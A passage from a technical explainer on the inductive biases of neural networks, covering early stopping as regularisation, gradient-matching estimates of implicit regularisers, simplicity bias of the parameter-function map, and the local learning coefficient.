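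In the example with A and B, suppose the initial variance is 1 at each input. After training on A, the variance at B is 0.92 for ordinary networks and 1.95 for the modified networks, although their average predictions are the same. Someone who fitted a prior to the averages alone would therefore overestimate how much predictions vary between ordinary trained networks.

### Early stopping as a penalty

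A penalty on the weights often corresponds to a prior, so we can also look for the penalty that would give the same result as a given training procedure. Ali and colleagues derived this penalty exactly for linear regression with early stopping.

Let $X$ be the matrix of inputs for $n$ examples, and let $s$ be an eigenvalue of $X^\top X/n$, which measures how much the inputs vary in one direction. Starting from zero, $t$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ fit a fraction $1 - (1-\eta s)^t$ of the final coefficient in that direction. A quadratic penalty of strength $q$ fits a fraction $s/(s+q)$. The fractions are equal when

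$$q = \frac{s}{(1-\eta s)^{-t} - 1}.$$

For all directions together, the penalty is $\theta^\top \Lambda^{(t)} \theta$, with

$$\Lambda^{(t)} = V S\left((I - \eta S)^{-t} - I\right)^{-1} V^\top,$$

where $S$ is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues and the columns of $V$ are the corresponding directions. Stopping after $t$ steps gives exactly the same coefficients as running to convergence with this penalty added to the average squared error, if $\eta s$ is below 1 in every direction.

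With $\eta = 0.1$ and $t = 10$, the penalty is about 0.54 for $s = 1$ and 0.95 for $s = 0.1$. Early stopping therefore shrinks the coefficients more in directions where the inputs vary little. After 100 steps, the penalties fall to about 0.00003 and 0.058, respectively.

Unlike a true prior, this penalty depends on when training stops. A learner stopped at step 10 would appear to have a much narrower prior than the same learner stopped at step 100. The penalty also depends on the training inputs, though not on their labels. If a new data set varies more in the direction where $s$ was 0.1, the penalty in that direction changes.

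Even copying every example once rules out a fixed prior. The copying leaves $X^\top X/n$ unchanged, so the penalty added to the average error stays the same. But twice as many examples should count as twice as much evidence, so the prior would have to become twice as strong to keep the same influence.

*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) extends the equivalence to arbitrary learning-rate schedules, using a separate penalty strength for each direction. With large steps, however, the equivalent penalty need not correspond to any prior. For example, one step with $\eta s = 1.5$ fits 150% of the coefficient, which requires a penalty of $-s/3$. A Gaussian prior with a negative penalty would give more weight to larger coefficients, so its total weight would be infinite.

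### Estimating a penalty by matching gradients

For most training procedures no one has derived such a formula. The gradient-matching method of Rudoler and colleagues estimates the penalty from the trained weights instead. It assumes that the weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the sum of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ and some unknown regulariser $\mathcal{R}$. At a minimum the total gradient is zero, so the two gradients must cancel:

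$$\nabla \mathcal{R}(\hat\theta) = -\nabla \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta).$$

We can compute the right-hand side from the network and its training data. For the left-hand side, we choose one or more candidate regularisers and find the strengths that bring their combined gradient closest to the right-hand side. This is an ordinary regression with one data point per weight.

Suppose a model has weights (1, 2) and a loss gradient of (−0.3, −0.6). The candidate $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ has gradient $\lambda(1, 2)$, so $\lambda = 0.3$ cancels the loss gradient exactly. If the loss gradient were (−0.6, −0.3), the best fit would be $\lambda = 0.24$, which explains only 64% of the squared gradient. A low percentage can mean the candidate is wrong, but noisy gradients can also cause it.

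The trajectory version applies the same idea to individual steps. If the weights change by $\Delta\theta$ in a step with learning rate $\eta$, the method regresses $-\Delta\theta/\eta - \nabla\mathcal{L}$ on the gradients of the candidate regularisers. Researchers can combine many steps to estimate one constant regulariser, or fit each step separately to see how the regulariser changes.

Rudoler and colleagues first tested whether they could recover penalties they had added themselves. They trained networks with 200 hidden units on artificial data, using an elastic net, which combines a penalty on the absolute values of the weights with one on their squares. They tested six strengths of each penalty, with ten data sets for every combination.

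Their first attempt failed, probably because the absolute-value penalty has a sharp corner at zero. They then replaced that penalty with a version that is quadratic for weights smaller than 0.001. With this change, the estimates were accurate for penalties of intermediate strength. Weak penalties had too little effect on the gradients, and strong ones pushed most weights below 0.001, where both penalties are quadratic and their gradients are proportional.

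The ten-weight linear regression described earlier tested Ali and colleagues' early-stopping formula, which predicts all 55 distinct entries of the symmetric penalty matrix. Rudoler and colleagues kept the inputs fixed, generated new labels from new coefficients for each run, and stopped every run at step 500. The ten runs recovered the matrix to numerical precision.

Fewer runs would not have been enough. After nine runs, one direction is still perpendicular to all nine weight vectors, and adding a penalty in that direction alone would not change any of the equations.

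Resampling a single data set worked less well, because each resample has different inputs and therefore a slightly different penalty. Resampling also requires noisy labels, because without noise the retrained weights barely differ. When the label noise had a standard deviation below about 6, the matrix estimated from 100 resamples was further from the true matrix than a matrix of zeros was.

Rudoler and colleagues also fitted a diagonal matrix, with only ten unknowns, to a single run. Training to convergence with this penalty reproduced the early-stopped weights exactly, even though the matrix was wrong. A small example shows how this can happen. At the weights (1, 1), the matrices

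$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

both give a penalty gradient proportional to (3, 3). At (1, −1), they give (1, −1) and (3, −3). Anyone who saw only the first run could use either matrix to explain it, but they would lead to different predictions on a data set that called for weights near (1, −1). Reproducing a trained model is therefore weak evidence that we have found its regulariser.

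**Step size.** Gradient descent with finite steps does not quite follow the continuous path down the loss. Barrett and Dherin had calculated that it stays closer to the continuous path for a loss with an extra penalty of

$$\frac{\lambda}{p}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta p}{4},$$

where $p$ is the number of weights. For the loss $\theta^2/2$, a step with $\eta = 0.1$ takes the weight from 1 to 0.9. The continuous path would reach 0.9048 in the same time, and with the extra penalty it would reach 0.9003.

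Rudoler and colleagues measured this difference in networks with five hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, with widths from 50 to 1,600 and learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Their estimates of $\lambda$ agreed with $\eta p/4$. They describe the result as a calibration of the method, since for small steps the match already follows from the calculation.

This penalty does not rank solutions that fit the data perfectly, because the loss gradient is zero at all of them and so the penalty is zero too. It can still influence which solution training reaches by changing the path the parameters take.

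Dropout switches off hidden units at random during training. Theoretical work on linear models had linked it to a penalty on squared weights whose strength adapts to the data. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 digit classifiers with different dropout rates, depths and widths, and fitted a single penalty on the squared weights to each classifier. The penalty explained only a small part of the loss gradient.

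They then took ten networks trained with a dropout rate of 0.3 and retrained them from the same starting weights, replacing dropout with the fitted penalty. Median test accuracy was 98.35% with dropout, 97.85% with the penalty, and 97.86% with neither. The penalty's estimated strength was about one billionth, and it had essentially no effect on accuracy.

All of these networks classified every training image correctly, so the method had little loss gradient to match. This limitation also applies to the earlier model $f(x) = ax + bx^4$. Gradient descent ends at a perfect fit, where the loss gradient is exactly zero, so gradient matching finds no regulariser. The trajectory version also finds none, because every update in ordinary gradient descent equals the gradient step.

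Yet the learner has a bias, since rescaling one weight changed its predictions. That bias comes from the starting point and the scaling of the weights, neither of which makes the update differ from the gradient. Gradient matching can therefore miss the bias that plain gradient descent already has, although it can detect what dropout or early stopping adds.

There may also be no exact regulariser. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that even for a single ReLU neuron, no informative function of the weights exactly describes which perfect fit gradient descent selects. Vardi explains that any such function would have to be constant everywhere except at zero. The weight norm does describe the selection approximately. If gradient descent starts from zero and reaches a perfect fit, its weight vector is at most twice as long as the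 shortest one that fits.

Other researchers reduce inductive bias to a single number. Boopathy and colleagues (2024) use the negative log of the probability that a random hypothesis reaches a given test error. Immer and colleagues (2022) use the probability of the data under the best simple model built on a network's internal representation. Rudoler and colleagues note that such numbers measure the amount of bias but cannot be used to test competing accounts of what produces it.

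### From weights to functions

If $\mathcal{R}(\theta)$ is the right penalty, then $e^{-\mathcal{R}(\theta)}$, suitably scaled, is a prior density over the network's weights. To get a prior over functions, we also have to account for how the parameter-function map stretches and folds weight space.

Stretching alone can change which function is most probable. Suppose a line has slope $m = e^\theta$, where the weight $\theta$ has a standard normal prior. The most probable weight is $\theta = 0$, which gives a slope of 1. But equal intervals of $\theta$ cover wider ranges of slopes as $\theta$ increases, which spreads the probability more thinly. The density of the slope is therefore highest at $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37.

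Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, give the general correction for the case where different weights always produce different functions:

$$p(f_\theta) = p(\theta)\,\det\left(J^\top J\right)^{-1/2}.$$

The matrix $J$ contains the sensitivities of the outputs to the weights, and the tangent kernel is built from the same quantities. In a linear model $J$ is constant, so the correction is the same for every function and we can ignore it, which is a large part of why the linear case is convenient. Qiu and colleagues show that in a nonlinear model we can redefine the weights to make any chosen setting the most probable, without changing what the model can express.

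The most probable function also depends partly on our choices, because the correction depends on which inputs we use to compare functions. Qiu and colleagues had to choose a distribution over inputs. The probability of a set of functions does not depend on such choices. In the example above, the slope has a 50% chance of being below 1 whether we calculate that chance from $\theta$ or from $m$.

Folding occurs when many parameter settings give the same function. The determinant is then zero, so the correction fails. We instead have to add up the probability of all those settings, as the initialisation prior does. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the many symmetries of neural networks make this difficult.

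In the toy network $f(x) = abx$, the prior suggested by penalised training differs from the one a Bayesian learner would use. With the penalty $(a^2+b^2)/2$, the smallest penalty that gives a slope of $m$ is $|m|$, which suggests a prior proportional to $e^{-|m|}$. Under that prior, the slope is within 0.01 of zero about 1.0% of the time. If we instead draw $a$ and $b$ from the standard normal distributions that correspond to the penalty, this happens about 3.6% of the time. The difference arises because penalised training finds the setting with the smallest penalty, while a Bayesian learner also counts the many settings with larger penalties that give nearly the same slope.

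### When the features change

The kernel results assume that the output's sensitivities to the weights stay fixed during training. These sensitivities act as the features the network uses to fit the data, and in most practical networks they change. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that with a fixed kernel, nothing that happens inside the network affects how it learns, and concludes that the fixed-kernel case cannot be the crux of deep learning.

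A network studied in Vardi's survey shows what goes wrong. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs in which each coefficient is a difference of squares, $w_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2$. All the $u_j$ and $v_j$ start at the same value $\alpha$, so the network initially computes the zero function whatever $\alpha$ is. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, the product $u_j v_j$ stays constant, and from this we can work out that the learning speed of coefficient $j$ is proportional to

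$$\sqrt{w_j^2 + 4\alpha^4}.$$

If $\alpha = 10$, the speed rises by only about 0.001% as a coefficient grows from 0 to 1, so the kernel is practically constant. If $\alpha = 0.1$, the speed rises 50-fold, so coefficients that have started to grow then grow faster than the rest. The same kind of feedback makes deep linear networks learn in stages.

The two networks can learn different functions. Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and label 2. Vardi reports that as $\alpha$ becomes very large, training selects the coefficients that fit this example with the smallest sum of squares, here (0.4, 0.8). As $\alpha$ approaches zero, it selects those with the smallest sum of absolute values, here (0, 1). On the new input (1, 0), the predictions are 0.4 and 0, respectively.

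At the start of training, however, both networks learn all coefficients at equal speed. If we inferred the prior variances from these early speeds, we would get the same prior for both networks and predict 0.4 for each, which is correct only for large $\alpha$.

Whether the kernel stays fixed depends on more than the scale of the starting weights. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that the parametrisation also matters, and that researchers developed some ways of scaling very wide networks specifically to keep features changing. Infinite width alone therefore does not guarantee a constant kernel. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives the conditions in a simplified model, where two scaling exponents determine whether the kernel stays constant in the limit or changes substantially while the model learns.

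Researchers can measure the kernel again at later checkpoints, but those measurements do not give a prior in the same way, because by then the kernel reflects the data the network has learned from. In the network with $\alpha = 0.1$, a late measurement would show high speeds for the coefficients that the training example required.

A fixed prior might still describe such a learner if the prior is not a single Gaussian process. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) discusses work that writes the prior of a Bayesian network as a mixture of many Gaussian processes, each with its own kernel. Learning features then means shifting weight, by Bayes' rule, towards the kernels that suit the data. But this describes networks that learn by Bayesian updating, so applying it to gradient descent would require separate evidence that gradient descent agrees with Bayesian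 updating.

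## Which functions does a network produce when its weights are drawn at random?

The networks tested so far mostly produce simple functions when their weights are drawn at random at ordinary scales. Researchers estimate $P(f)$, the probability of a function $f$ under the initialisation prior, by drawing the weights many times and counting how often $f$ appears.

For a single neuron with two binary inputs, we can work out the probabilities by hand. Suppose the neuron outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and both weights are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. A quarter of the time both weights are negative, and the neuron always outputs 0. Another quarter of the time both are positive, and it outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1. If the signs differ, the function depends on which weight is positive and which is larger in magnitude, which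 gives four more functions with a probability of 12.5% each. The other ten of the 16 possible functions never appear, including "exactly one input is 1", which no single neuron can compute.

### Why probable functions should be simple

Algorithmic information theory defines the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ as the length of the shortest program that produces it. If we write a program by flipping a coin for each bit, we get any given program of length $l$ with probability $2^{-l}$. The probability $P(x)$ that a random program produces $x$ is therefore at least $2^{-K(x)}$, so a string with a ten-bit program has a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that $P(x)$ is also at most a constant times $2^{-K(x)}$, a result known as the coding theorem.

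The theorem applies to universal computers, and no program can calculate $K(x)$ for every string. *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) derives a weaker version for ordinary rules that turn inputs into outputs. For a neural network, the rule is the parameter-function map, which takes weights as inputs and gives functions as outputs.

If we know the map and the number of possible inputs, we can run the map on every input and list the outputs with their probabilities. A standard method then gives each output $x$ a binary code of about $1 - \log_2 P(x)$ bits, where $P(x)$ is its probability, so more probable outputs get shorter codes. For example, an output that appears once in 1,000 draws gets a code of about 11 bits. Every probable output therefore has a short description.

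This description relies on knowing the map. If the map is itself simple, including it adds little to the length, and the bound depends only on the complexity of the output. Dingle and colleagues use the practical form

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f) - b},$$

where $\tilde K$ is an estimate of complexity, usually from a compression algorithm. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $f$. We can estimate $a$ by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs by the highest complexity of any output, and the default value of $b$ is zero.

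The map must be simple and nonlinear, and it must have many outputs but far more inputs. Its outputs must also not be mainly pseudorandom, like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look complex to a compression algorithm. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* argues that neural networks meet these conditions, though it calls the one about pseudorandom outputs perhaps the least understood. The map counts as simple because a short program can read a list of weights and evaluate the network, while the list of a function's outputs grows exponentially with the number of binary inputs.

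A map that is not simple can favour some outputs without favouring simple ones. Dingle and colleagues multiplied binary strings by a 32 × 32 matrix of random 1s and −1s, then set each entry of the product to 0 if it was negative and 1 otherwise. Over half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but these probable outputs were no simpler than the rest. The matrix takes 1,024 bits to specify, far more than a 32-bit output. Simplicity bias appeared when they instead built matrices by repeatedly shifting one simple row. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) notes that researchers still do not fully understand which systems show simplicity bias.

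The bound is only an upper limit. Mingard and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that it does not require a map to be biased, since a map that made all functions equally likely would also satisfy it. Simple functions can also be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) found that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so these outputs have a limited share of the total probability.

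### Seven binary inputs

Researchers test whether networks are biased by counting functions in a small system. Seven binary inputs can take 128 combinations, so a function is a string of 128 labels, and there are $2^{128}$ (about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$) functions. In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis used a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and drew its weights up to $10^{10}$ times.

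They ranked the functions by frequency and found that the formula

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln\left(2^{128}\right)}$$

fitted the results well, where $r$ is a function's rank. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$. From this formula, they estimated that $P(f)$ varies by 39 orders of magnitude. Their sample could show only about ten of these directly, so the rest is extrapolation. Drawing the weights from different distributions made little difference.

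All the high-probability functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, a measure of simplicity based on the number of distinct patterns a compression algorithm finds in the string of labels. A string of 128 zeros scores 7 and an alternating string 0101… scores 21, while random strings typically score well over 100.

### Many more complex functions

The 2018 result did not establish that simplicity bias makes networks generalise well, because researchers could not vary the bias much to see how it affected generalisation. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to vary it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They also pointed out that the strength of the bias matters because complex functions far outnumber simple ones.

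There are $2^K$ binary descriptions of length $K$, and few of them can be shortened, so the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. The probability that random weights produce any function of complexity $K$ is

$$P(K) = \sum_{f:\,K(f)=K} P(f).$$

Suppose there are exactly $2^K$ functions at each complexity level $K$. The table compares the total weight of three levels under two priors, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

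| Complexity $K$ | Number of functions | Total weight if $P(f) \propto 2^{-K}$ | Total weight if $P(f) \propto 2^{-0.8K}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| 50 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 1 | 1,024 |
| 100 | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 1 | 1,048,576 |

Under the first prior, the higher probability of each simple function exactly offsets the small number of simple functions, so every complexity level is equally likely. Under the second, a single function of complexity 10 is still about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as probable as one of complexity 100, but a random draw is about 260,000 times as likely to have complexity 100 as complexity 10. A network can therefore give each simple function a much higher probability than each complex one and still produce mostly complex functions.

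### The ordered and chaotic regimes

Mingard and colleagues varied the bias in networks with ten hidden layers of 40 tanh units, which squash their weighted inputs to between −1 and 1. They drew the weights from a normal distribution whose standard deviation was $\sigma_w$ divided by the square root of the layer's width, as is usual, with $\sigma_w$ ranging from 1 to 8.

Random networks fall into two regimes, separated at about $\sigma_w = 1$. Below this value, in the **ordered regime**, signals from different inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers, so different inputs tend to get the same label. Above it, in the **chaotic regime**, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until their labels look unrelated. In the limit of infinite depth and infinitely large weights, all functions are equally likely.

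In the ReLU networks, however, $P(f)$ barely changed with $\sigma_w$. This is expected because, if a ReLU network has no bias terms, multiplying all its weights by 3 rescales its output but does not change the output's sign, which determines the label.

In samples of $10^8$ draws, the tanh networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ had a nearly flat $P(K)$, like the first prior in the table. With $\sigma_w = 8$, $P(K)$ rose steeply towards complex functions. The simplest functions still had an estimated $10^{25}$ times the average probability, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex ones.

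Mingard and colleagues then trained networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs perfectly and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random gets half of the test labels wrong on average. Networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ made far fewer errors than those with $\sigma_w = 8$ on simple target functions, but both did poorly on very complex ones. Over 1,000 training runs per network and target, the function learned most often with $\sigma_w = 1$ was typically simpler than the target, while the functions learned with $\sigma_w = 8$ were typically more complex.

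Another test used 100 training inputs and discarded all learned functions above a chosen complexity. Raising this limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the random learner's error but hardly affected that of the networks with $\sigma_w = 1$, which rarely learned complex functions anyway.

Changing $\sigma_w$ could also affect how training proceeds, so the difference in test error might not be due to the prior. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results of training from $P(K)$. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is about 0.1% for $\epsilon$ = 10% and $m$ = 64. They averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions they found at each level of complexity and multiplied it by $P(K)$. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that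 training found, for both values of $\sigma_w$. This suggests that the prior explains most of the difference in these networks. It doesn't establish whether gradient descent generally samples functions in proportion to $P(f)$.

The starting scale can also matter when the prior stays the same. ReLU networks trained on squared error generalised poorly when their starting weights were large, even though $P(f)$ barely depends on the scale in these networks. The ResNet-9 experiments described earlier provide similar evidence.

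A bias towards simple functions does not help with every target. Averaged over all $2^{128}$ target functions, every learner gets half of the unseen labels wrong. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), simplicity bias implies that solutions that generalise well occupy a large volume of weight space. This follows only if the functions we want networks to learn are simple.

### What counts as simple

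Lempel–Ziv complexity does not fully capture which functions networks favour. Mingard and colleagues also studied networks with five binary inputs, where each function can be written as a string of 32 labels. Repeating 0011 eight times gives the function that copies the fourth input, and repeating 1001 eight times gives the function that checks whether the last two inputs are equal. Both strings have a Lempel–Ziv complexity of 20.

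Trained on 16 examples, the network with $\sigma_w = 1$ learned to copy the fourth input. The equality function never appeared in $10^8$ random draws, and the trained network generalised less well on it. The network did worse than random guessing on parity, which depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. But with seven inputs and 100 training examples, it learned both equality and parity well.

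Lempel–Ziv complexity also depends on the order in which we list the input strings. For seven-bit inputs listed in numerical order, the function that copies the first bit scores 21 and the one that copies the fourth scores 28. A fully connected network with random weights must produce these two functions equally often, because its weights have the same distribution for every input bit.

The 2018 experiment gave similar results with other measures, including the length of the shortest Boolean formula for a function and how often changing one input changes the output. These measures correlate but do not always agree. For example, a measure based only on the proportion of 1s rates 0101… as highly complex. It misses part of the bias, because even among target functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, networks made more errors on those with higher Lempel–Ziv complexity. *Deep learning generalizes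 because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* leaves open which measure best captures the regularities of real data.

The architecture also affects how complex these functions are. In the 2018 experiment, adding layers beyond the second made random ReLU networks produce simpler functions. In tanh networks in the chaotic regime, extra layers make the functions more complex. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that researchers have designed activation functions that favour complex functions.

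### Images and transformers

In the 2025 paper's *Peer Review File*, one referee called the setting "extremely unrealistic" and objected that nobody uses such a network in practice. Mingard and colleagues replied that the network can compute all $2^{128}$ functions and can easily be made to overfit, which is the puzzle they wanted to explain. They also obtained very similar results for infinitely wide networks.

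This is a good defence of the network's size, but the small number of inputs is still a limitation. With 20 binary inputs, a function is a list of over a million labels. Only the most common functions would appear more than once in any feasible sample, so we could not estimate $P(f)$ for the others by counting.

For images, researchers therefore use rougher methods. In 2018, Valle-Pérez and colleagues sampled weights for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured complexity as the share of images whose label a small change could alter. More probable labellings were simpler by this measure.

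Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Larger starting weights and more layers increased the test error. On digits, larger weights also made random networks produce more complex labellings. When they randomised 25% or 50% of the training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more simplicity-biased networks shrank. These results fit the pattern from the small system, but the image data sets were too big to predict the results of training from the prior, as they had for the small system.

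Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also seem to favour simple functions. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites evidence that this bias is stronger in transformers than in LSTMs, an older architecture for sequences. Studies of transformers often measure complexity by sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a random transformer always computes a function with at least one zero-sensitivity input, where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. For long inputs, about 37% of all possible Boolean functions have no such input, so random transformers never compute them.

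The function FIRST copies the first bit of its input, so flipping that bit always changes the output. A very short program can compute FIRST, so low sensitivity is not the same as low Kolmogorov complexity. Theory predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn FIRST, but in experiments they learned it at practical input lengths. A result about random weights and very long inputs may therefore be a poor guide to what trained transformers can learn.

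$P(f)$ also contains no information about the features a network learns, because it describes the network before training. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from biases that the optimiser adds to the initial simplicity bias.

### When the bias does not help

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changed the activation functions of simple fully connected networks to test whether biases other than simplicity can work better. It concluded that simplicity bias is very effective on average, but that some tasks benefit from different biases. It also found that a network's bias depends on design choices, especially the activation function.

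A strong simplicity bias can be harmful when the inputs are noisy. Suppose a label is the parity of four bits and each recorded bit has a 20% chance of being wrong. The parity of the recorded bits then matches the label only about 56% of the time, so the data are only weak evidence for the true function.

*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) constructed a "trap" function that exploits this weakness. Transformers trained on noisy inputs generally failed to learn the function, though some came much closer than others. Adding a "simplicity penalty" to the loss brought the vast majority of models significantly closer to the true function. In other experiments, the penalty had little effect and no model came close to the true function.

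## What does the local learning coefficient measure?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how quickly we run out of nearly optimal weights around a solution as we demand a lower loss. A lower LLC means more of the nearby weight settings are almost as good. If two solutions have equal loss, a Bayesian learner with enough data favours the one with the lower LLC. Unlike the probabilities of functions under random weights, the LLC can be estimated for a single trained network with millions of weights.

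### Volume near a solution

Suppose training ends at weights $w^*$, a local minimum of the loss $L$. Here $L$ is the average loss over the whole data distribution, not just the training set. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than $\epsilon$. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a result of Watanabe's to show that as $\epsilon$ approaches zero,

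$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity.

With one weight and the loss $w^2$, the good weights lie between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. That interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. With the loss $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the LLC is 1/4. The curve $w^4$ is flatter at the bottom, so the interval shrinks more slowly as $\epsilon$ falls. Cutting $\epsilon$ to a hundredth removes 90% of the good weights under $w^2$ but only 68% under $w^4$.

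The loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima form a cross. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the area with a loss below $\epsilon$ is

$$4\sqrt{\epsilon}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right).$$

The exponent is again 1/2, but the extra logarithm makes the multiplicity 2. The table shows the share of the weights between −1 and 1 that is good enough at two values of $\epsilon$.

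| Loss | Share with loss below 0.0001 | Share with loss below 0.000001 | LLC at zero | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1% | 0.1% | 1/2 | 1 |
| $w^4$ | 10% | 3.2% | 1/4 | 1 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 0.008% | 0.00008% | 1 | 1 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | 5.6% | 0.79% | 1/2 | 2 |

The toy network $f(x) = abx$, whose loss is $a^2b^2$, has an LLC of 1/2 both at $a = b = 0$ and at $a = 0, b = 1$. The extra room we found earlier around $a = b = 0$ affects only the multiplicity, which is 2 at $a = b = 0$ and 1 at $a = 0, b = 1$.

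We can also read the LLC as a number of bits. Halving a small $\epsilon$ divides the volume by about $2^\lambda$, so *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes the learning coefficient as the number of bits needed to specify a setting twice as close to the truth. With an LLC of 10, each halving of $\epsilon$ leaves about one in 1,024 of the good settings.

For more complicated losses, Watanabe's method changes variables until the excess loss near each point is a product of powers, $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$, times a factor that is never zero. If the change of variables stretches volume in proportion to $u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}$, the LLC is the smallest value of

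$$\frac{h_j + 1}{2k_j}.$$

The multiplicity is the number of variables that share this smallest value. For $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, setting $w_1 = u$ and $w_2 = uv$ gives $u^2(1 + v^2)$ and multiplies area by $|u|$. So $h = 1$ and $k = 1$ for $u$, and the LLC is 1. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a suitable change of variables always exists for analytic functions, which equal their power series near every point. Finding one for a realistic network is usually impractical.

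### Weight counts and curvature

If the loss curves upward in every direction, like a bowl, the LLC is $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of weights. Classical statistics uses this value as its measure of complexity. Because the value is the same at every minimum, we cannot use it to determine which solution a learner favours.

The loss surface of a neural network is far from bowl-shaped. Lau and colleagues trained a network with about 1.86 million weights on handwritten digits and estimated an LLC of around 1,000. A bowl-shaped minimum would have an LLC of half the weight count, or about 930,000. In deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearity, the exact learning coefficient tends to fall as the number of layers rises, even though each layer adds weights.

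Another common approach uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a bowl, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, give the volume as proportional to

$$|\det H|^{-1/2}\,\epsilon^{d/2}.$$

The curvature changes the constant in front but not the exponent. The loss $100w^2$ has a tenth as many good weights as $w^2$ at every $\epsilon$, yet both have an LLC of 1/2. If the loss has no curvature in some direction, the determinant is zero and the formula no longer applies.

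The LLC is half the number of curved directions if the loss is exactly flat in all the others. The loss $w^4$ has no curvature at its minimum but isn't exactly flat there, so this count gives zero when the correct value is 1/4.

The Hessian also changes when we change a network's weights without altering its function, for example by multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse, such as this one.

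Replacing $a$ with $c^3$, as we did earlier with the toy network, does not qualify because the inverse is not smooth at zero. This substitution turns the loss $a^2$ into $c^6$ and lowers the LLC from 1/2 to 1/6, although the model can still compute the same functions. The LLC therefore depends on both the function and how the network represents it.

### The free energy formula

Volume matters to a Bayesian learner because the posterior weight of a region is a sum over all the settings in it. If $L_n$ is the average negative log-likelihood on $n$ training examples and $\varphi$ is the prior over weights, the free energy of a region $U$ is

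$$F_n(U) = -\log \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

A lower free energy means a higher posterior weight. Watanabe's free energy formula, applied to the region around $w^*$, gives

$$F_n(U) = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows. The term $nL_n(w^*)$ measures fit. The term $\lambda \log n$ arises because settings whose excess loss is below about $1/n$ are nearly as probable as $w^*$ itself. Their volume is roughly proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, and minus the logarithm of that is $\lambda \log n$.

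Suppose solution B has a lower loss than solution A by $\delta L$ but a higher LLC by $\delta\lambda$. If we ignore the smaller terms, the two free energies are equal when $n\,\delta L = \delta\lambda \log n$. This gives a critical sample size $n^*$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta L}.$$

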